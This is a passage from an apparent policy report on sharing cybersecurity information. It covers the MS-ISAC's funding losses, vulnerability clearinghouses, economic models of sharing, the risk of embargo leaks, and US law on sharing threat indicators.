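The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. When one of them reports an unfamiliar attack, the centre's staff alert the rest. The centre also has nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors on government networks and collects data from security software on about 400,000 devices, so it can learn of an attack on a county even if nobody there is free to write a report. AIS generally could not do this because it relied on what participants chose to send.

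Federal subsidies kept membership free for more than 20 years. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half the centre's budget, and the remaining federal funding ended that September, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The centre's non-profit parent, the Center for Internet Security, spent about $1 million a month to keep it going and introduced fees. The lowest fee, for governments with annual budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

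The centre had 18,574 members when its federal funding ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%. More than half of those remaining, 2,895, were local bodies covered by the 15 states that pay for all their localities. By November, 16 states did so. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local organisations lost access as a result. Kentucky reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price.

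The old total probably overstated how many governments used the service. Because membership had been free, a city could stay on the list for years after its staff had stopped reading the alerts. In June thousands of localities had neither paid nor cancelled, and the centre was removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. But disuse can't explain all of the losses, since states such as Washington left for lack of money.

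The Center for Internet Security, which operates the MS-ISAC, says in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the cuts have had a minimal overall effect on the threat intelligence its remaining members receive. In 2024, before the cuts, its analysts had already dropped several stale or repetitive sources, including some federal ones. Federal sources supplied over 35% of the incoming data, but on average less than 2% of that data was unique and shareable. The Center now sells memberships, so it has an interest in saying that quality has held up, but auditors and researchers also found large volumes of repetitive data elsewhere. The Center's figures don't measure the effect on governments that no longer receive the alerts.

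The warnings about those governments are still predictions. Comparing attacks on governments that left with attacks on similar ones that stayed would test them, but the centre has not published such a comparison. Flaws found by AI have added to the concern. In a letter of 7 May published by Senate Democrats (2026), Senator Charles Schumer asked the Department of Homeland Security how it would get fixes to the owners of local hospitals, water systems and power grids, and said this was the worst possible time to weaken the MS-ISAC.

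Some federal money may return. States can now spend federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*, describes a Senate bill from June that would go further by restoring MS-ISAC's own funding.

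### What carries over to unfixed flaws

Trust matters more for flaws than for indicators, because a leak does more damage. If an indicator leaks, the attacker can switch to another server and defenders lose one clue, but if a flaw leaks, attackers can target every organisation that runs the program until each one installs a fix. Some federal agencies hesitated to put even indicators into AIS because foreign participants might see them. Clearinghouses have a stronger reason to restrict early access, and so does Microsoft, whose early-warning programme informs security companies of flaws before the patches come out. Senders can use Traffic Light Protocol labels to tell recipients what they expect, but the labels are weak protection for a secret worth a lot of money to a dishonest recipient.

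Clearinghouses need to share vulnerabilities with a small group before disclosure, then distribute fixes as widely as possible afterwards. A published fix also helps attackers, so outsiders who haven't installed it are in more danger than before. An ISAC, by contrast, can serve only its members without making outsiders less safe. The MS-ISAC's losses are a bad sign for wide distribution, because small local governments are among the hardest users to reach.

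Context is easier to supply for a flaw than for an internet address, because the clearinghouse's engineers can run the attack themselves. They can confirm a flaw that nobody else has seen, so they don't need a filter like the COVID-19 coalition's, which depended on other people's earlier detections. They can't test an address as simply, because a server that behaves normally today may have attacked someone yesterday.

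Flaws also stay relevant for longer than indicators. An indicator may be worthless after a day, but a patch for an old flaw still protects anyone who runs the faulty version. Automatic delivery helps less with patches, because a bank has to test a new version of a library before using it, whereas a computer can add an address to a block list in seconds. A feed like AIS would help a clearinghouse most with detection and firewall rules, which public STIX sources have rarely included. Lightwell and Athena would therefore be doing something new if they delivered tested rules to many companies at the moment of disclosure.

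Indicator feeds and clearinghouses both require staff at the receiving end. Subscribers to a poor indicator feed have to judge thousands of entries, and much of that effort is wasted. Clearinghouse members avoid most of that judging but still have to install the fixes. A town with no security staff gets little from either service unless someone else, such as its state government or software supplier, does the work.

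Of the conditions that earlier sharing bodies depended on, stable funding applies most directly to the proposed AI-ISAC, a sharing centre for AI companies, which would need it as much as they did. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among the priorities for AI security, but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. Legal support can lapse as well. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps the 2015 Act's protections in force only until 11 December.

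Interrupting a clearinghouse would do more harm than interrupting an indicator feed. If AIS shut down, its subscribers would stop receiving new indicators, and the old ones would soon expire. A clearinghouse that shut down would leave behind secret, unfixed flaws, and someone would have to keep them safe, finish the patches and tell the maintainers. A clearinghouse could also lose its main source of findings as suddenly as AIS did in 2022, for example if its members relied on one AI model and the government ordered that model offline, as it did with Mythos.

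## Why would competing companies share what they know?

About three quarters of the organisations on Luxembourg's sharing platform never shared anything with the wider community, and incentives may explain much of that. Suppose two rival banks each know something that would help the other, and sharing it leaves the sharer 2 units worse off and the other bank 5 units better off.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B withholds |
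| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank A shares | Both gain 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| Bank A withholds | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If B shares, A gains 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 2 by sharing. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get 0, when they could each have gained 3 by sharing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bank that takes information without giving any is a free rider.

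Sharing takes staff time, since someone has to write the report, remove confidential details and answer questions. Customers may lose confidence in a bank that admits a problem, and some may sue. The bank also gives rivals information it paid to obtain. These drawbacks depend on what the bank shares. It admits its own failure when it reports a break-in, but reporting a flaw in a public Java library reveals little more than that the bank uses the library. Reputation should therefore matter less in a clearinghouse than in an ISAC.

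### Free riding on security spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that firms may withhold information even if sharing it costs nothing. In their model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security and pass on some of what they learn. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to make this total as small as possible:

P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

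L₁ is what a breach would cost firm 1, and P₁ is the probability of one. Firm 2 spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of the results. The probability of a breach falls as either firm spends more, but each extra dollar lowers it less than the one before.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each of two firms would spend 10 on its own, and an agreement obliges both to share half of their security information. Each then spends 6.67 and receives information worth 3.33 from the other, so it has the same protection for a third less money. In other versions, protection can rise or fall. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because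 it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses from breaches.

Suppose firm 1 stops sharing but firm 2 continues. Firm 2 has to spend the full 10 again, and firm 1 receives half of that, so firm 1's own spending falls from 6.67 to 5. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to themselves would share nothing. In this example firm 2 gains nothing by withholding too, since it spends 10 either way, but if sharing took even a little staff time, that would be reason enough to stop.

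Even if the agreement were enforced, each firm would still spend too little on security, because it ignores the benefit of its spending to the other. Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that it cares about those losses as if they were its own. To set the subsidy, the sharing body would need to know how likely each member is to suffer a breach and how much it would lose, which few banks would want to tell a clearinghouse.

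### Why a firm might help its rival

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out competition by assuming that a firm neither gains nor loses when the other suffers a breach. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes competition by modeling two firms that sell similar products. The firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices.

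Sharing has a "leakage cost" in this model, because customers may hear about the sharer's problems and leave. The worry about leaks is realistic, since in January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT after accusing it of passing information about flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors.

But sharing also reassures the rival's customers, which lets the rival charge more. The sharer can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. A firm can profit from helping its competitor this way because the competitor has less reason to start a price war. This effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, so Gal-Or and Ghose find more sharing in more competitive industries. They also find that larger firms share more. Even so, the firms share less than would be best for them jointly, and the amount best for society is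 higher still.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a firm gains more from the first bit of sharing than it loses through leaks, so the firms always share something. If sharing instead reduced demand for the rival's product, neither firm would share. And if shared information lowered the rival's cost per unit, the rival could cut its prices, and free riding would become a problem again. The model shows how competition could encourage sharing, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

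The large, competing banks that joined Lightwell and Athena first are the kind of firms the model predicts would share. But big banks also had early access to Mythos and could afford the fees, so their membership is weak evidence for the model.

In both models, firms exchange knowledge that each can already use by itself. This fits a clearinghouse badly, because a bank that finds a flaw in a library often can't do much about it. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, says banks approached the company because AI models had found flaws that the banks were not equipped to fix. The two models of sharing also leave out everyone outside the sharing body, including users whom a published fix can endanger. Few people choose a bank because it reports flaws in Java libraries, so the gain in customers that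 Gal-Or and Ghose describe is probably small.

Companies may still free ride on each other's work to find vulnerabilities. If ten banks use the same software library, each can save money by leaving the other nine to scan it.

### How a clearinghouse changes the payoffs

The most important change is that the reporting bank gets something back, which in Lightwell's premium tier is a fix for the exact version it runs. Suppose this fix is worth 4 to the bank in the first example. If the other bank withholds, the bank now gains 2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. If the other bank shares, it gains 7 by sharing and 5 by withholding. Sharing is better for the bank in both cases, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

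This works only if the bank cannot get the same fix by waiting for someone else to report the flaw. Waiting may become more tempting as AI models improve. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. But a bank running an unusual old version of the software cannot count on anyone else to request a fix for it.

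Pooling the work also makes fixes cheaper. If a fix costs 6 to write, three banks that each write their own spend 18 in total. If they split the cost of one fix evenly, each spends 2. In Akrites' *Open Letter*, rivals such as Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft say that critical industries all run on the same open-source libraries, which gives them a reason to repair those libraries together.

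A clearinghouse could also exclude banks that don't contribute. If withholding meant losing access to the other bank's information, A would get 0 by withholding and 3 by sharing. But an operator can't see the flaws a member has found and kept to itself. Lightwell avoids this problem by charging money instead of requiring findings, though a paying customer can still benefit from the flaws others report without reporting its own.

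Banks also have more reason to share when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they exchange information in rounds, and each stops for good once the other withholds. A bank that withholds gains 5 once and nothing afterwards, while sharing gains it 3 every round. If there is at least a 40% chance of another round after each one, sharing does at least as well. This works only if the banks notice when one of them withholds. Anonymous reporting reduces the harm to a bank's reputation, but it makes withholding harder to notice because it hides who contributes. An operator could address this by recording members' contributions itself and hiding the names from other members.

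Customers and regulators can also press banks to share. If they imposed a penalty of more than 2 for withholding, each bank would do better by sharing. But they can't see what a bank withholds either, so they are more likely to ask whether it belongs to a clearinghouse than whether it has reported anything. According to The Stack, Red Hat is not entirely comfortable with customers using Lightwell to reassure regulators.

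The clearinghouses' operators also compete with each other. If only Lightwell knows about a flaw, that knowledge doesn't help Athena's members, and vice versa. Ashesh Badani of Red Hat admitted that the groups might duplicate effort for a while, and expected that only "two or three" of them would eventually remain.

### Should paying customers get fixes first?

Selling fixes raises money for work that volunteers cannot do. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Poireault that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many projects also lack reliable funding for upkeep. A maintainer who can barely keep up with the current version is unlikely to repair one from eight years ago, but the companies that still run the old version can pay someone to fix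 it.

Developers had a similar argument about Red Hat in 2023, when it cut back public access to the source code of its main Linux product. Red Hat answered that it contributes its code upstream and that its staff spend long hours backporting patches to code five to ten years old or older. Some readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, agreed. One commenter on *Red Hat cutting back RHEL source availability* (2023) pointed out that Red Hat maintains software long after the original projects have dropped it, and also pays for many upstream projects. A commenter on LWN's *McGrath* (2023) doubted that companies like Red Hat were a good way to fund free software, because a developer might live where the company doesn't hire, or be on bad terms with its business partners. Both sides have a point, because Red Hat can pay for a lot of upstream work while many maintainers receive none of the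 money.

LWN was also unenthusiastic about Lightwell. Its article *IBM's "Project Lightwell"* referred to a "claimed" $5 billion investment and said that the press release mentioned sharing with upstream projects only "toward the bottom".

#### How long do non-members wait?

In *IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell*, the analyst firm theCUBE Research liked the plan overall but asked who would govern the disclosure timelines and whether smaller firms and community projects would get the same fixes. It warned IBM and Red Hat not to appear to "privatize open source security".

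Red Hat's Julio Guijarro compared the choice to the one Linux users already have between paying for support and waiting for the upstream patch. For Red Hat's own Linux, the wait seems to have been short. A commenter on LWN's *McGrath* (2023) said fixes for serious flaws went to paying customers first and reached the public CentOS Stream version minutes, hours or days later. A similar delay for Lightwell would be a minor complaint, but Red Hat has set no public limit for Lightwell, and its general embargo policy allows for weeks.

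Waiting weeks is also riskier than it used to be. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective and faster patching more urgent.

Some maintainers are giving up embargoes for all but the worst flaws. In October, curl's maintainers announced that reports of low- and medium-severity flaws should go straight to the project's public issue tracker. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) calls this a great idea and wants other projects to do something similar, since they are "drowning in vulnerability reports". If many do, everyone will read about these flaws at the same time, so a clearinghouse will have less early access to sell, though it could still sell the backports.

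#### Do backports stay behind the paywall?

Sending a fix upstream may not help people who run older versions. Roi Nisimi, a guest on Bressers's podcast, looks for "backport gaps", which are security fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a released version. According to Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, such gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too. If IBM sends a fix to the newest version of a library and keeps the backport for subscribers, everyone else on the old version still has the flaw, and the public fix helps attackers find it.

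IBM's offer of free access for universities, charities and think tanks applies only to institutions in the United States and excludes small companies and local governments. IBM could publish its backports on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, as Chainguard promises to do with Athena's, and still charge for tested, signed packages. Some customers with their own engineers might then stop paying.

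Another option is to pay the maintainers directly. In October many websites went down during a week of problems with PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of sites. In response, Quintin (2026) called for more funding in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That money could improve current versions for everyone, but donors have little reason to maintain an obsolete library for a few banks that would rather not upgrade, so it is fair to charge those banks for the work.

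Charging for early access to a fix for the current version is harder to defend. Everyone who runs that version needs the fix, and a longer wait for the public makes a subscription more valuable. But Red Hat also has a reason to keep the wait short, because it does not want to maintain separate versions. A published maximum delay would let outsiders check which of these incentives is stronger.

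## Can a shared pool of unfixed flaws be kept secret?

Early access to a fix is worth paying for only while attackers don't know about the flaw. An embargo gives programmers time to write and test a patch. If several vendors use the faulty code, it also lets them publish their patches on the same day, so that attackers can't study one vendor's patch and then attack another vendor's customers.

Unfixed flaws in a shared pool are hard to keep secret because so many people need to know about them. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, estimates that a couple of dozen people at one company may see a single report, once managers, lawyers and executives join the developers. A clearinghouse multiplies that number by the number of its members and partners. Jericho thinks two vendors can often keep an embargo, but twenty will very likely break it.

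### Leaks by partners

Clearinghouses want to tell firewall makers about flaws before the flaws are made public. Microsoft has long done something similar through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its monthly patches, so that they can block attacks on customers who haven't installed the patches yet.

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, which lets people operate a Windows computer from elsewhere. Two days later the company learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Wee (2012), a Microsoft director, wrote that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to its partners. SecurityWeek reported that it also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. In May, Wee (2012) announced in *MAPP Update* that a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies,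 had broken its non-disclosure agreement and that Microsoft had expelled it. The patch was already out when the code appeared, so the leak mainly left customers less time to install it.

The 2025 case was more serious, but the evidence of a leak is weaker. It involved flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to the security news site teiss. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July and released a patch the next day, but hackers got around it, ProPublica reported.

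Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, suspected that a partner had passed on the details. He noted in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak* that partners got their first notice two weeks before the patch and that attacks began just before it came out. Microsoft was investigating a possible leak by 25 July, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). The dates are consistent with either a leak or an attacker finding the flaw independently, as someone else had done in May. Beijing denied involvement in the attacks.

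That July Microsoft restricted early access for companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government, which would include China (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025)). These partners now get general information six hours before the patches are released, and they don't get code that demonstrates the attack. Under an older version of Microsoft's rules, every new partner received its data 24 hours ahead. Other partners still get 24 hours or, with a good record, five days. Microsoft also invites a small group to test its guidance, but does not disclose how much notice that group gets.

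These limits make a security company's customers safer from a leak but less well prepared for an attack, because six hours' notice leaves the company little time to write a rule, test it and send it out.

### Fixes that give the flaw away

Embargoes also end early by accident. In November 2023 the firmware maker Phoenix Technologies published its advisory on LogoFAIL, a group of flaws in the code that starts a computer, eight days before the agreed date. Jericho describes this as a mistake.

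Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of processor flaw that let one program read another's data, were a much bigger secret. Google researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. They had to publish on 3 January instead, after outsiders worked out the purpose of a series of unusual operating system changes. Jericho blames a vendor that quietly put fixes in a public repository and thought nobody would recognise them. The embargo had still lasted about seven months, so the largest vendors got most of the time they had planned for.

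The makers of Linux systems had much less luck keeping Dirty Frag secret. The flaw lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, sent it to their private "distros" list on 7 May 2026 and asked for a five-day embargo. Openwall (2026), which runs the list, records that the embargo lasted about four hours. A developer named Trevor had noticed part of the fix in Linux's public code and worked out an attack from it. He had used no AI and never heard of the embargo. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," he told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). The full set of patches was not ready when the embargo ended.

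A clearinghouse for open-source software runs the same risk whenever it submits a fix upstream. The maintainer can review the fix in private, but anyone can read it once it is in the public code.

### Outsiders who find the same flaw

Independent discovery was common long before AI. Jericho cites a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six researchers found separately. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens and got very different answers.

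*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws they used in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. In its Android sample, 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days. The RAND flaws came from a private stockpile whose owners had chosen them for lasting value, and the study missed any that an outsider found but did not disclose. *Taking Stock* counted duplicate reports about popular software that many people were examining, which is closer to a clearinghouse's situation.

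For flaws found by AI, the evidence so far comes mostly from people who receive the reports. In April 2026 Clemens Lang, a Red Hat engineer, wrote on the Openwall mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, replied that such duplicate reports about the kernel, the core of Linux, were arriving within a few days. Torvalds made the same complaint in May.

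The kernel's developers have since changed their rules. In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) drafted a passage telling people to treat any bug they find with AI's help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reported that the kernel project had adopted the new documentation. It also gave Tarreau's estimate that reports to the security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years.

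Chainguard's experience suggests the opposite, since its members' findings rarely overlap. Both accounts could be right. Researchers all over the world scan the current Linux kernel, whereas Athena's members scan their own applications, which often contain old versions that few outsiders would bother to check. If so, a clearinghouse can keep flaws in old, obscure software secret more easily than flaws in the latest version of a popular package.

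Another test shows how little an attacker may need to know. The security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code that contained some of Mythos Preview's best-known findings. Aisle reported, in an account Jericho quotes, that all eight detected the main FreeBSD flaw. Finding a flaw in a few selected lines is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so the test doesn't show that the small models match Mythos. But it does mean that revealing the name of a faulty file or function can be almost as dangerous as sharing the full report, which adds to the concern about letting Lightwell's members see one another's requests.

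### A simple model of secrecy

An illustrative model shows how these risks combine. Suppose outsiders rediscover a flaw at a rate of r per day, and each of N members leaks it at a rate of m per day. If the rates are constant and the events are independent, the chance that the flaw stays secret for T days is

exp(−(r + Nm)T)

Let m be 0.00005, so that a member would leak a given flaw about once in 55 years. The model then gives these results:

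| Rediscovery rate per day (r) | Members (N) | Days (T) | Chance of staying secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 50 | 30 | 87% |
| 0.002 | 500 | 30 | 44% |
| 0.002 | 500 | 5 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 30 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 7 | 92% |

Even if each member is very reliable, a leak becomes likely when there are enough members. How long they have to keep the secret matters just as much, and 500 members can keep a secret for five days as well as 50 can for thirty. A clearinghouse could therefore tell a few engineers first and the other members only in the last few days before the flaw is made public.

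The rate of 0.002 is roughly what the Android sample implies, since 20% in 90 days is about 0.0025 a day. RAND's estimate implies a rate about fifteen times lower. The higher rate of 0.01 is a guess at the effect of AI, and may be too low for the Linux kernel. If outsiders rediscovered half of the kernel's flaws within a week, r would be about 0.1, and 50 members would have a 5% chance of keeping a flaw secret for 30 days, almost regardless of how trustworthy they were.

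In the model, every rediscovery ends secrecy. That is too pessimistic, because a second researcher who reports the flaw privately does no harm. But attackers don't report the flaws they find, so counts of duplicate reports omit the rediscoveries that matter most.

At least 105 days passed between Athena's first patches and its first disclosures. Under the model, with 28 members, a flaw would have a 70% chance of staying secret that long at the lower rediscovery rate and a 30% chance at the higher one. The rates are invented, but waits of several months look hard to justify unless few outsiders are likely to look for the flaws.

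### Breaches, and the case for several pools

The model leaves out the worst case, an intruder breaking into the store and taking every flaw at once. Mozilla announced a smaller breach of this kind in September 2015, saying that someone had used a stolen password to read 185 private entries in its bug tracker, including 53 about severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those 53 when the intruder read about them, but it believed the intruder had used one flaw to attack Firefox users.

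A clearinghouse would hold details of flaws in many companies' software, so it would be a more attractive target for hackers than any one company. Katie Moussouris raised this concern about Gold Eagle, whose reports go into a central government database. In an interview with Cybersecurity Dive, she asked why hackers would break into more than a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

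Chainguard's Dan Lorenc shares the concern, and wrote that one pool of everybody's secret flaws would be "a skeleton key for the whole internet". But Lorenc uses the same phrase for small clearinghouses that can't afford good security, and concludes that there should be a few large ones. Dozens would interfere with each other, since one pool's disclosure can expose a flaw that is still secret in another. Chainguard runs one of the large clearinghouses, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

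Lorenc also argues that a pool is "a flow, not a vault". Flaws leave the pool once they are fixed and disclosed, so the amount an intruder can steal depends on how quickly that happens as well as on how many flaws come in. In a steady state, the number of flaws in the pool equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one stays. A clearinghouse that receives 100 flaws a day and discloses each after 10 days holds 1,000, while one that receives only 20 a day but takes 90 days holds 1,800.

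Mozilla's case partly supports this, since quick fixes had made most of the stolen severe flaws much less useful. But the argument depends on the thief looking once and leaving. An intruder who went unnoticed in the large clearinghouse for 90 days would see the 1,000 flaws there at the start and another 9,000 as they arrived, so a lasting breach of the larger clearinghouse is more dangerous even though it fixes flaws faster.

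Lorenc also wrote that if Chainguard's pool is growing, "we're failing". By that test Athena began badly, because its intake doubled within a month of launch, long before it disclosed anything. Some of the findings were probably false or duplicates, but the number of real flaws waiting for disclosure must have risen.

Splitting the flaws among several clearinghouses makes a total loss much less likely, though the average loss stays the same. Suppose each clearinghouse has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year. With one clearinghouse, there is a 5% chance of losing everything. With four independent clearinghouses that each hold a quarter of the flaws, the chance of at least one breach rises to about 19%, but a single breach exposes only a quarter of the flaws. The chance that all four are breached in the same year is less than one in 100,000.

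The benefit of splitting disappears if every store has a copy of every flaw. Any breach then exposes everything, and the chance of a breach is 19% with four stores instead of 5% with one. This is a danger for a company such as JPMorganChase, which could report the same flaw to three of the new bodies. Splitting also increases the expected loss if the smaller stores are easy enough to break into. At a 10% risk each, the four stores would lose twice as much on average as the single one.

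There are other reasons to have more than one clearinghouse. Governments won't want details of flaws in their critical infrastructure to pass through another country's pool, and Lorenc notes that Australia's banking regulator tells banks to avoid depending too much on one supplier. Several clearinghouses make sense if each flaw belongs to one clearinghouse and the others learn only what they need to avoid a clash. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", but the operators have not published one.

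### How long should an embargo last?

Secrecy also affects how quickly vendors patch flaws. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu argued in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) that a vendor left alone will patch later than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the harm from attacks. A disclosure deadline partly reduces this delay. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues found that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

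That is a good reason not to let a vendor extend an embargo indefinitely, but it doesn't mean the shortest embargo is best. An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then declined. Users therefore need their protections ready on the day of release. Pressure also works better on a company that can move staff to the problem than on a volunteer working alone. The developer Greg Dahlman, as reported by iTnews, similarly argued that shorter embargoes don't close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them.

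Linux developers already set short limits on secrecy. The distros list allows at most 14 days and prefers fewer than seven, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The kernel's own security team will normally hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases (Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*). The kernel team starts counting when a fix exists, but the distros list starts when the report arrives, so a flaw may have to be disclosed before anyone has a fix. For that reason, the kernel team advises finders not to contact the list until the maintainers have accepted a fix.

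Short embargoes have remained workable on the list even as reports have increased. It handled 91 embargoed reports in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). The median embargo hardly changed, going from 7.01 days in those months of 2025 to 6.73 days from January to October 2026.

Several embargoes in 2026 exceeded the 14-day limit, but the longest recorded durations are misleading. The list counts an embargo as lasting until somebody posts to its public counterpart, even if the flaw is already public elsewhere. An entry for the text editor sed shows 32 days, although the flaw was public elsewhere after 11. The longest embargo, at 57.65 days, was for a report whose sender had asked for 90 days and which the list eventually published under the label "AI slop".

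Some groups have shortened their embargoes because of AI. CPANSec (2026), the security group for packages in the Perl programming language, cut its standard embargo from 28 days to 14. It reasons that if AI can easily find a flaw, users need to know about it, even if no fix exists, so they can take other precautions.

Bachmeyer (2026) goes further in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He wants maintainers to refuse all embargoes on AI-found flaws and fix them in public, since nobody can know who else has used the same tool. Another participant in that discussion called publishing such findings "absurd", because it would give attackers an even greater advantage. Bachmeyer's rule makes sense for the kernel, which has many developers who can fix a flaw within days. It works much less well for an old library with one tired maintainer, because attackers would read the report at once and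 the fix could take weeks.

Red Hat prefers embargoes of under 45 days for its products in general, but 45 days looks long for flaws in popular code. In the model, a clearinghouse with 50 members has a 57% chance of keeping a flaw secret for 45 days at the higher rediscovery rate. A clearinghouse could instead set the limit by the type of flaw, with a week or two for the current version of a popular package and longer for an obscure old release.

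### Limiting what people learn

The distros list also lets members tell only colleagues who need the information to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect the distributor's most essential systems. These colleagues must first accept the same terms. A member that leaks must immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, then investigate and explain how it will prevent another leak. In the model, such rules lower m, and Athena's plan to match each flaw with the partners who can use it lowers N.

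Embargoed details can now also reach language models. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation proposed that developers avoid using AI to write patches or descriptions for embargoed flaws, in case the model reveals them to others. Dahlman replied that an embargo of 14 days or less is far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so the flaw would be public before a model could repeat it. That eases the concern about training, but the details may still be on the AI company's servers, where a breach could expose them.

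An operator can also share a mitigation without the exploit, as Microsoft does with its restricted partners. Under the kernel's similar rule for AI-found bugs, the finder describes the bug publicly but offers the code that triggers it to the maintainers only in private. On the distros list, finders may delay publishing an exploit after the flaw is public, normally for up to 30 days. Withholding the exploit slows attackers who need a working example, but Chainguard's experiments turned an advisory into an attack in under an hour, which suggests that the delay may not help much.

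A mitigation can reveal the flaw too. A firewall rule has to describe the traffic it blocks, and a repaired package contains the changed code. The distros list therefore bars its members from giving customers even an undocumented fix before the embargo ends. Lightwell and Athena do distribute fixes early, since these are a large part of why their members join. Each bank that installs an early fix is better protected, but also becomes another place from which the flaw can leak.

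## What does the law protect, and what does it require?

A bank that sends an unfixed flaw to a clearinghouse takes legal risks. The software's vendor could sue it for revealing the flaw, a regulator could ask why it was running faulty software, and someone could accuse it of colluding with the rival banks that help with the fix. In the United States, the main protection against these risks is the 2015 Act, which Congress keeps renewing for only a few months at a time. Sharing under the Act is voluntary, while the European Union and China require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities.

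### What counts as an indicator

The Act protects two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The legal definition of "indicator" covers much more than the signs of an attack that ISACs exchange. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), indicators include information needed to describe or identify a security vulnerability, a way to exploit one, or the harm an incident caused.

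A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A security control is a safeguard against unauthorised efforts to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. Whether a flaw in an AI model counts as a security vulnerability depends largely on this definition of a security control.

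A defensive measure is anything that, when applied to a system, detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's system without consent. A bank can therefore share a firewall rule under the Act, but not a program that wipes the attacker's server.

#### A bug in a Java library

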